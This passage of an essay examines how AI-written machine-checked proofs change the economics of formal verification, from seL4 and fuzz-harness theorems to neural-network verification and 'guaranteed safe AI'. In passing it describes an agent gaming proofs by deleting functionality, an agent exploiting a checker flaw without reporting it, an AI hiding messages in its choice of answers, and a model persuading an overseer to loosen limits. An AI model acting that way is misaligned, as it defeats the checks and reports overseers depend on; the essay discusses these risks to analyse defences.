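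The civilian companies at the summit seem to have come to seL4 by a different route. ABB's researchers evaluated the open-source kernel with Microkit, the Sydney group's free toolkit, and NIO develops its own software. Neither appears to have used a supplier that grew up on HACMS contracts. They needed a kernel they could download, which Australian public money and the 2014 release had given them. HACMS may still have helped by making seL4 famous and paying for the virtual-machine support that many later projects use. Kry10 comes closest to the kind of supplier HACMS's backers had in mind. It reports both government and commercial customers but has not disclosed how much of its income comes from each.

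## Has AI made formal verification cheap enough for the market to supply?

In October and November 2026, two private projects announced about 187 million lines of machine-checked proof about widely used software. The seL4 proofs had grown to about a million lines by 2022, after eighteen years of work. AI agents wrote the new proofs, so proof writing, which used to take most of the labour, is becoming cheap. People still have to decide what to prove and describe the machines that run the software. Much of that work would benefit so many companies that none has a strong reason to pay for it alone.

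### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the verification start-up Theorem and began with existing tests. Many open-source libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service for fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of random inputs and reporting any crashes. Each library comes with a fuzz harness, a short program that passes the random bytes to the library's functions.

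Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned these harnesses into theorems. A compiler combines a library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors, with added checks that make the program crash after an invalid memory access instead of silently carrying on. Software then combines the binary with Theorem's mathematical models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. In outline it reads:

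*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion.*

An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects always to be true. The statement to be proved must hold however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory. A Claude agent writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's core checks it.

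If a bug in the library makes the statement false, the agent repairs the library and tries to prove the statement for the new binary. The agent could easily cheat by removing functionality, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The designers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported results for 239 harnesses across 123 libraries. The agents also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. The Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with some 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions.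 *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines, but 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would total 143 million, much closer to OpenNET's figure.

### What a no-crash proof leaves out

A decompression function that returned an empty file for every input would never crash. Some harnesses also compress the input, decompress the result and fail unless the original comes back. A proof about such a harness rules out this function, but not a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged. seL4's proof of functional correctness is much stronger, because the specification describes the permitted results of every kernel operation.

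Claude also proved one result of this stronger kind. According to OpenNET, it proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows RFC 1950, the format's published standard. People had agreed on that standard long before anyone tried to prove that the code met it.

A no-crash proof can also miss crashes, because it covers only what the harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library they wrote. A program opens a 64-byte file and asks the library for the next *n* bytes. The library should stop at the end of the file, but it compares *n* with the file's total length instead of the length remaining. A program that reads 40 bytes twice therefore gets bytes 0 to 39 and then bytes 40 to 79, and the last 16 are outside the file.

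The library's harness opens the file, reads once and closes it. The first read is always safe, so an agent can prove that the harness never crashes on any input. But an ordinary program that reads the file in pieces may trigger the bug.

Real harnesses have similar gaps. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public and found that the harnesses call 22.1% of a library's functions on average. The figure is 58% for the zlib library and 0.7% for Varnish, a program that speeds up websites by storing copies of their pages. The group's replacement harnesses try any legal sequence of calls and reach 89.3% of the functions.

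Proofs about the replacement harnesses will be harder to write because, as with seL4, the prover has to find invariants. These must hold through any number of calls, such as that the reading position never passes the end of the file. The group has spent a decade on fuzzing and is promoting its own alternative, but anyone can check its function counts.

The proofs also don't cover the x86 and Arm processors on which most users run these libraries, or the C libraries most of them use, as Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge.

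### Proving that Signal keeps its secrets

Google DeepMind aimed for a stronger kind of theorem with AlphaProof Code. A person guides one AI agent in writing the specification in Lean. Once the specification is approved, a team of other agents searches for proofs without human help. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that the system accepts a proof only if Lean's core confirms that it proves the approved statement, so an agent can't succeed by weakening the theorem.

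The team used this system on libsignal, the code that the messaging service Signal uses to protect conversations. The proofs establish several properties, including:

- **Authentication:** a message comes from the person it claims to come from.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** a conversation becomes private again after a theft, once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

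Some of the proofs are symbolic: they assume that encryption works perfectly, so an attacker can copy, delay or forge messages but can't read one without the right key. Others are computational. They treat keys and messages as strings of bits, and show that an attacker could break the protocol only by breaking one of its components, such as an encryption method. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof covers an attacker with a future quantum computer who tries to learn the secret that two users agree on at the start of a conversation.

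These theorems apply to a small command-line program, compiled for 64-bit Arm, that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. They do not cover the code that generates keys, so they would not help users whose keys an attacker could guess.

The team also ran a small but useful test of whether its theorems were strong enough to rule out real mistakes. It put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and machine-checked proofs showed that each version violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

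| | seL4 (2009) | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | 239 RISC-V binaries | one 64-bit Arm binary |
| Main result | the code does only what a full specification allows | no crashes on inputs under 64 MB | security properties of two-person conversations |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | about 180 million | about 6.5 million |
| What people have to trust | specification and assumptions about hardware | harnesses and models of RISC-V and Linux | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model |

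DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", about half the paper's figure. The two figures may cover different parts of the work.

### Why proof length no longer measures effort

Suppose effort still rose in proportion to proof length, at the seL4 team's rate of about 13,000 lines per person-year. The AlphaProof Code proofs, which took DeepMind four weeks, would then have taken 500 person-years, and the Anthropic and Theorem proofs nearly 14,000.

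The same change has happened in mathematics. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to produce a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. Galois reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that an earlier version of Claude completed many complex proof steps but needed an expert as its "project manager".

Ratios of proof to code are now just as uninformative. The 2009 seL4 proof had about 27 lines for each line of C it covered. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight for the CompCert compiler. Anthropic and Theorem needed about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. The smallest library that Lim and colleagues examined has 290 lines, so a proof of typical length would have some 2,000 lines per line of code. Much of that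 proof presumably deals with other code in the same binary. Agents also have no particular reason to write short proofs, since nobody will read them.

People still have to read the specifications and models. One reviewer checking 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read the 26,000 trusted lines in AlphaProof Code. That is longer than the whole project took, so review is likely to become the slowest step unless several people share it.

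A rough calculation suggests how much the proofs themselves might cost. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose a line of proof takes 12 tokens, a million tokens cost $25, and the agent generates 100 tokens of reasoning and failed attempts for each one it keeps. A proof of 600,000 lines would then cost

*600,000 × 12 × 100 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $18,000,*

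and all 239 would cost about $4.3 million, roughly as much as the first seL4 proof. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and Lim and colleagues still list the token cost among the things that need to come down. Even at $180,000, though, a medium-sized company could pay for a proof about software it depends on.

### Proofs are also worth more

AI has recently made it much less reasonable for the makers of an obscure program to hope that no skilled attacker will spend weeks studying it. In a report on Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft expects its own patch counts to keep rising for some time. Each patch removes a bug that somebody has found, whereas a proof can exclude a whole class of bugs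 before anybody finds them. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes this case. Anthropic and Galois both sell products or services that benefit from the argument, but the increase in patches is hard to dismiss.

AI-written code is another source of demand for verification. Gavran (2026) points out in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that programmers often don't understand code that an agent wrote for them and need some other reason to trust it. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. For this reason, he expected in *Prediction* (2025) that much cheaper proofs would change the economics of verification.

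In the earlier example of fifty companies, no single company would buy a $6 million proof. If the price fell to $60,000, even a company that valued the proof at $150,000 would gain $90,000 by paying for it alone. Some companies might still wait for others to pay, but buying the proof alone would also be a sensible choice.

Now suppose the proof also needs an accurate model of the processor, which costs $5 million to build and which anyone can use once it exists. The total cost is again far more than the proof is worth to any one company. The market failure is now in the shared work that the proof depends on, rather than in the proof itself.

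### Will companies pay for the shared work?

AI companies will probably pay for some of this work. Private companies led both of the autumn projects, DeepMind has put its proofs online, and the proofs for 32 of the Anthropic and Theorem libraries are public. An AI company can gain from such work even if a library's users pay nothing, because the result advertises its models. The work may also protect the company's own systems. Anthropic, for example, writes that much of its infrastructure relies on the open-source projects it scans for bugs. Google already pays for OSS-Fuzz and is adding an AI agent that repairs the bugs the service finds.

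Verification start-ups are also multiplying, according to Keles. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes using AI provers from two young companies, Harmonic and Logical Intelligence, on cryptographic code already in use. Existing tools translated the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, libraries of mathematical definitions supplied the specifications, and the AI provers completed the proofs. Companies that own valuable code can now buy this kind of help.

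Shared models, meaning precise descriptions of processors, programming languages and operating systems, are harder to sell. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, argue that nearly every proof about software depends on such models and that many of them are missing. The language C is an example. One part of the compiler GCC assumes that it matters where a memory address came from, while another treats addresses as plain numbers, and different optimisations are safe under each assumption. Many companies would benefit from a better definition of C, but none controls the language or would get the benefit to itself.

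They think hundreds of millions of dollars would pay for a big step forward. This is more than a typical DARPA or ARIA programme costs, but a tiny fraction of spending on AI. University funding is a poor fit, because somebody has to maintain the models indefinitely, and companies are hiring away the researchers who could build them. Both work in the field that would receive the money, and they wrote before that autumn's results.

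The security firms Zellic and V12 began building a model of x86 programs in mid-September 2026. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that by 30 October they had a machine-checked proof about a complete program using glibc, the usual C library on Linux. In glibc, one function that compares two pieces of text takes 316 instructions, compared with 14 in the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. If two small firms can get this far in six weeks, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod's estimate may be too high.

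But the proof assumes one particular processor and allows the program to crash during startup. The model also covers only programs that do one thing at a time. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod warned that separate projects would produce models that do not fit together, and this may already be happening. In less than three weeks, three groups of companies announced proofs based on different models: one for RISC-V in Rocq, one for 64-bit Arm in Lean and one for x86 in Lean. Companies will evidently pay for the models they need, but there is much less evidence that they will combine them, test them thoroughly against real hardware and maintain them for everyone.

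### Specifications that somebody has read

AI can write specifications too, but often gets them wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number makes 3ˣ equal 5, so the theorem is trivially true because it never applies, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

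Tolmach and Klaus cite one test in which 89.5% of an AI agent's mathematical statements were valid Lean, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another, AI-written specifications of real systems were nearly always grammatical but matched the code only about 46% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but anyone can see what is wrong with their example without having to trust them.

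The owner of a product knows what the product should do and can afford to have someone read the specification. For a shared library, the rules are often scattered across code and documentation. AI can help collect them, and Lim and colleagues needed only light inspection to check their 29 harnesses. But they left out OpenSSL, the library that had the Heartbleed bug, because it offers more than 2,000 functions and they thought a harness for it would be too large to review properly. So the libraries that most need a reviewed specification may also be the ones for which it costs the most to write.

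Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod suggest a cheaper way to start. Developers can write a partial specification in an ordinary programming language and use it to check test results, without proving anything. This helps them find bugs immediately, which gives a company its own reason to pay for the specification. The company can also use the specification in a proof later.

Poor specifications could also make the lemons problem worse. "Formally verified" may now describe anything from one safe sequence of calls to a full proof of correctness, and many buyers cannot tell the difference. Keles is optimistic about verification but writes that hearing somebody has verified a system does not inspire much confidence, partly because people mean such different things by "verified".

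### Checkers and upkeep

The software that runs and checks proofs can also fail. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib. The proof did not cover Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses when it runs, and the fuzzing found a buffer overflow there.

A flaw in a proof assistant's core would be worse, because it could let the assistant accept a false theorem. People writing proofs by hand would rarely hit such a flaw, but an agent that makes millions of attempts might, and would have no reason to report it. One defence is to check proofs with two independently written cores. Lean (2026) notes that disagreements between them reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Lean, and any of them could pay for another core alone because cores are small. Cores are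 therefore probably the easiest of the shared parts to fund privately.

Upkeep is a more persistent cost. As with seL4, changed code needs a new proof. So does a new compiler version, because these theorems are about binaries. According to the same Lean presentation, an older generation of automatic proofs broke after minor edits to the code. AI agents may make repairs much easier, and they don't need years of training on a particular kernel, but somebody still has to pay for them. On the assumptions above, proving four releases a year would cost $72,000 for each harness if the agent started from scratch each time. Reusing earlier proofs should reduce this, but many open-source projects have no budget. Google considers constant scanning with the best AI models too expensive for most of them.

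Volunteer-run projects also need time to deal with the results. When Claude found a bug, it eventually proved the theorem for its own repaired version of the library, so users benefit only if the maintainers accept the repair or somebody else distributes it. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified code.

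AI companies may well keep publishing useful proofs about such programs. But a company that wants to advertise a new model gains more from verifying another famous program than from updating last year's proof for a little-known library. Unless a government or a group of users pays for updates, many of the 239 proofs could soon apply only to versions that nobody runs.

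## What could be proved about an AI system?

The proofs that AI agents wrote in autumn 2026 are about ordinary software, not about the models that wrote them. People can try to prove properties of the software and hardware around an AI model, of the trained network itself, or of the effects of the system's actions in the world. The surrounding software can already have guarantees like seL4's. Proofs about networks mostly cover small networks and narrow properties, and proofs about effects work only where people can describe the relevant part of the world mathematically.

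Suppose a company uses an AI model to drive a robot around its warehouse. The company might want a proof that the program running the model can control the motors only through a speed limiter and cannot read the payroll. It might also want a proof that the network that detects people in camera images will still detect a person after any small change to the pixels. Most of all, it would want a proof that the robot never runs anyone over.

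### The software around the model

seL4's integrity and confidentiality theorems hold for any programs that run on the kernel, even malicious ones. Nobody has to understand how an AI model works to apply them. Engineers could put the model in one compartment and the speed limiter in another, and give only the limiter access to the motors. They would also have to prove that the limiter itself is correct, but it might have only a few hundred lines of code. The theorem for the whole arrangement would be:

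*Whatever the model's output, the motors never receive a command above 2 metres per second, and no payroll data reaches the model.*

Since this holds for every possible model, the company could install a new one each month without repeating the proof.

The theorem needs the assumptions described earlier, some of which are hard to meet with large models. These models usually run on servers with many cores, using graphics processors or similar chips that read and write memory directly. The seL4 proofs cover neither multicore processors nor this direct memory access. For now, seL4 would be better suited to the small computer that runs the limiter than to the servers that run the model. The largest system with this kind of guarantee is probably Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, although parts of its proof were still unfinished in 2026.

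Isolation controls which data and devices a program can reach, but not whether the program uses them well or reports truthfully. The robot could fetch the wrong box, park in front of a fire exit or report a delivery it never made, all without violating the theorem. The tampered camera in HACMS was dangerous for the same reason. If the model can send messages to the warehouse manager, it might also persuade her to raise the speed limit.

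### How to prove something about a network

A neural network is a long calculation. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to the total. Training sets the weights, which make up most of the network's parameters. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness:

*If no pixel value in image x′ differs from image x by more than ε, the network gives x′ the same label as x.*

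This is useful only if the label for x was right. It also covers only small changes to one picture, so it does not show that the network will find a person who stands somewhere else.

A network with two inputs and three neurons is enough to show how such proofs work:

*h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)*

*h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)*

*y = h₁ − h₂*

Suppose the robot brakes whenever y is greater than 0. If its sensors read x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, then h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and y = 2, so it brakes. We want to prove that it still brakes if each reading is off by up to 0.6, that is, for every x₁ from 1.4 to 2.6 and every x₂ from 0.4 to 1.6.

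The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each neuron in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.8 and 4.2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 2.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2.2. The lowest value these ranges allow for y is 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, which is below 0, so the proof fails. But no input produces this value, since h₁ is 1.8 only when x₁ = 1.4, and h₂ is 2.2 only when x₁ = 2.6. The method allows this impossible combination because it treats the two ranges separately, even though both neurons depend on the same x₁.

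Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by writing each bound as a formula in the inputs. Here h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, because the sum is always positive. The graph of h₂ has a bend at zero, but it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

*h₂ ≤ (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2).*

Substituting both into the formula for y gives

*y ≥ (x₁ + 23x₂ − 2.2)/12,*

which is smallest when x₁ = 1.4 and x₂ = 0.4. It then equals 0.7, so the robot always brakes.

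The exact minimum is slightly higher, and we can find it by splitting the problem at the bend. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. Otherwise h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8. Splitting gives exact answers, but each neuron that might be on either side of its bend can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases, so verification tools split only where the linear bounds are too loose.

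Some properties are false. If the readings could be off by 1.1, for example, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −0.1 would be possible, which gives y = −0.2, and the robot would not brake. Verification tools therefore look for counterexamples as well as proofs.

### What the verification tools can do

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. It had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 results list 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created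 in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

The tools sometimes give wrong answers. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The organisers don't usually know the right answers in advance, so a false claim of proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. A few sets of problems do have known answers, including one with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A positive result from one of these tools still deserves less trust than a theorem in Isabelle, where a small core checks every step. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that can be checked separately.

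Many of the tools also prove results about exact numbers, whereas computers round. In the braking example, rounding errors would be tiny compared with the margin of 0.7. They matter when the margin is thin, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may hold on one computer and fail on another. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, goes too far in arguing that rounding makes the tools' conclusions "completely irrelevant".

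The table shows how much the competition's networks vary in size.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | the controller keeps the quadcopter stable |
| Filter for questions to a chatbot | about 4,000 | rewording a question does not change its category |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | advice on turning follows set rules |
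| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | small pixel changes do not change the label |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of image | 3.6 million | small pixel changes do not change the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | changing one or more pixels does not change the label |

The winner scored points on every set of problems in the main track, so it must have solved at least some of the VGG-16 problems, by proof or by counterexample. But each VGG-16 problem is only about changes to a single picture.

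The transformers are the most relevant to current AI because language models use the same basic design. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. A language model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and 13 million times as large as the bigger of the two transformers.

The chatbot filter shows that even a successful proof may leave out most of a system. One version of the filter recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. A language model first turns the question into 30 numbers, and the small network in the table then sorts those numbers into categories. The theorem covers only the small network, and only for values in a box around the rewordings that the researchers generated. A phrasing they didn't think of may fall outside the box.

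### Can anyone verify a language model?

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method that only runs the model and observes its output may have to try all of them to prove a property for every prompt. The seL4 team used invariants to cover all of the kernel's possible inputs at once, but nobody knows of comparable invariants for a large language model.

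Researchers have therefore tried weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2 (124 million parameters) keeps predicting the same next token after a tiny change to its input. For one size of change, the method certified this in 40% of test cases. But its bounds depend on a safety factor of 2, which the paper supports with 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model but does not prove. *BlockCert* (2025) also depends on tests, because it applies a theorem in Lean to errors measured on test prompts. The theorem is sound, but the measurements might not hold for other prompts, and the paper says it offers no guarantee for all inputs of a real language model.

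*BEAVER* (2025) describes a method that works on much larger models because it proves a different kind of theorem. The theorem gives upper and lower limits on the probability that a model will produce a forbidden response, such as one that reveals private information. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, so the method can explore the most likely responses and add up their probabilities. Suppose that, for one prompt, the safe responses found so far have a total probability of 90% and the forbidden ones 3%. The unexplored responses account for the other 7%, so the chance of a forbidden response is between 3% and 10%. Exploring more responses narrows the range, and the range is correct whenever the search stops.

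The researchers tested this method on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, so size alone does not rule out sound results about language models. But in this example the result covers only one prompt, and an attacker can choose another. The tool also needs a precise rule defining forbidden responses, which is easy to write for a particular password but much harder for bad medical advice.

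### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, not just its output. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that powerful AI should run only as programs with machine-checkable proofs of safety, on hardware that will not run anything else. They considered the inner workings of large neural networks "far too messy" to verify. They proposed using the networks to discover useful algorithms, which other AI tools would convert into ordinary code.

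Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* includes a small example in which an automatic tool extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add numbers. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove the program correct for all numbers, not just those in the training data. Addition has a short, well-known algorithm, but there may be no readable program that writes English as well as a language model does. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at.

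In the subtitle of their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find it. But some possible violations are infeasible in practice. A stranger could open a lock with a 128-bit code by guessing the code, so nobody can prove that he never will, but his chance on each try is about 3 in 10³⁹. A proof that the risk is this small would be good enough.

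Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept such limits on risk. Both Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. Their proposal has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

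For the warehouse robot, the specification could be that the robot is never moving when it touches an obstacle. The world model might state that its speed never exceeds 2 metres per second and that its brakes reduce this by at least 1 metre per second every second. Once a second, the verifier checks that the robot could continue at full speed until the next check and still stop in time:

*distance to the obstacle > vt + v²/2a,*

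where *v* is the top speed, *t* the time between checks and *a* the braking rate. With these numbers the robot needs 2 + 2 = 4 metres. If the obstacle is closer than that, a simple backup controller takes over and brakes.

This guarantee requires no knowledge of the AI model that steers the robot. Like the speed limiter, it works because a small, understandable program stands between the model and the motors. But it also depends on facts about the world. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 2 + 4 = 6 metres to stop, and a robot that relies on the 4-metre rule may crash.

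Errors in a world model can add up quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ.*

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. At one check per second, the robot would take 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes.

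Proofs about effects already exist for simple systems. In one set of competition problems, the tools try to show that a controller never leaves a set of safe states:

*If state s is in the safe set and the controller moves the system from s to s′, then s′ is in the safe set.*

This is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof. The systems in this set need only two to six numbers to describe their state. The world model for the quadcopter in the table is a small trained network that approximates flight in two dimensions, so a proof about it does not automatically apply to a real quadcopter flying in three dimensions. In another set, the task is to determine whether a network that chooses settings for a power grid would overload a line or exceed other physical limits. Some of these networks have up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs, but engineers have equations for how power lines behave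 and no comparable equations for warehouse workers or voters.

### Is the world too complicated?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world, and that the most serious AI threats are too complicated to model. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its onboard software, but software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof would not have reduced the other 80%.

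*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model does not have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery the floor is can assume the worst plausible braking rate, and the robot will stop earlier than it needs to. The model can include people in the same way. If someone might walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second during the three seconds it needs to stop on a dry floor, the engineer can add 4.5 metres to the safe distance.

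This works for people's movements but not for their beliefs. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could make a cautious model of human psychology. The most cautious model would assume that people might believe anything the AI tells them and act on it, so the verifier would have to reject almost every message. The article itself concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

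The two sides also disagree about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should not run without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating an entire human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, it would be enough to use a much simpler check, which compares every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and rejects the DNA if any pair might let the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would avoid simulating a body. However, the check covers only viruses that enter cells this way. It would not detect DNA that somebody inserts directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, which Dickson had also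 mentioned.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the more modest goal of a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If experts supply a list of dangerous sequences, the proof is mainly about the software that compares each order with the list. Such a proof is much more realistic, but it does not protect against unlisted dangerous sequences.

The specification is a problem even when the physics is simple. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about difficult cases. Easily measured substitutes may also fail once a powerful system optimises for them. For example, a robot instructed to minimise reported injuries could make injuries harder to report. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a specification too. This is true, but people using those approaches usually claim less. A company that has tested its robot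 for a year can report the number of accidents without first defining every possible harm.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to understand only enough of the world for one plan to work, whereas a verifier has to cover every relevant way things could go wrong. The attacker's world model might also exist only in the weights of a network that nobody can interpret.

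Another objection is that an AI could hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the specification, the choice of one can carry ten bits of information. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes also proving that the answer is unique. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which limits the message to one bit. This works well for problems with one right answer, but most practical tasks have many acceptable answers.

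The reply also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a backup if the world model turns out to be wrong. Every guarantee depends on assumptions, and monitoring can show when one of them has failed. This answers a critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The more serious problem is that monitoring may detect the failure too late. A robot that discovers the floor is wet only when it brakes may not have room to stop.

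Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not, in the near future, with models of the world or specifications of harm. The results of autumn 2026 confirm that AI can help with proofs. They do not settle whether it can help with models or specifications, because those projects verified software whose behaviour people could already describe precisely. Work on guaranteed safe AI has also moved towards software. ARIA (2025) widened its Safeguarded AI programme, which had concentrated on controlling physical systems, to include software and hardware verification.

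### Where the comparison with seL4 breaks down

Supporters of these proposals often cite seL4 and HACMS. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* credits HACMS with showing that formal methods can "eliminate all exploitable bugs". This overstates the result, because much of the vehicles' code had no proof. The comparison with seL4 is sound for the speed limiter and for the program that checks the robot's stopping distance. Both are small, people can say exactly what each should do, and engineers can design them to be easy to prove correct.

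The seL4 team designed its kernel to be proved, and changed it when a proof failed. But training adjusts a neural network's weights to improve its results on examples, regardless of whether anything can be proved about it. If a proof about the network fails, engineers usually can't find a faulty line and correct it. They can retrain the network, but this may change millions of weights and introduce new faults.

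Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 in each value, labelled 84% of the test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a tool could prove that the label was right and would stay right under such changes. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures were 57% and 35%.

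This penalty may shrink, as the slowdown did between the Unix kernel of the 1970s and seL4. But the seL4 team had a complete description of what its kernel should do. A network that is easier to verify would still need such a description, and nobody has written one for a model that answers any question a user might ask.

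## Does the HACMS model suit public funding of AI verification?

The HACMS model suits the software around an AI system, such as the code that keeps a model's weights secret or limits what an agent can do. It is much less suited to the trained model itself, because nobody has a large verified model to start from or a full specification to test a model against. ARIA, which runs Britain's main programme in this field, set out to develop mathematical guarantees for powerful AI but now concentrates on the security of ordinary software.

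### What DARPA had in its favour

seL4 and CompCert already existed when DARPA decided to fund HACMS. Fisher and colleagues call them "crucial" to that decision, because they gave the agency some confidence that the programme could succeed. Automatic tools had also been improving quickly. The best solver of 2002 for one basic kind of logic problem took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine.

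A government that wants proofs about the software around AI starts with more than DARPA had. Besides seL4 and CompCert, it has AI provers that have already worked on widely used code. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a test of off-the-shelf language models on 12,504 formal specifications. The models wrote programs with machine-checked proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean.

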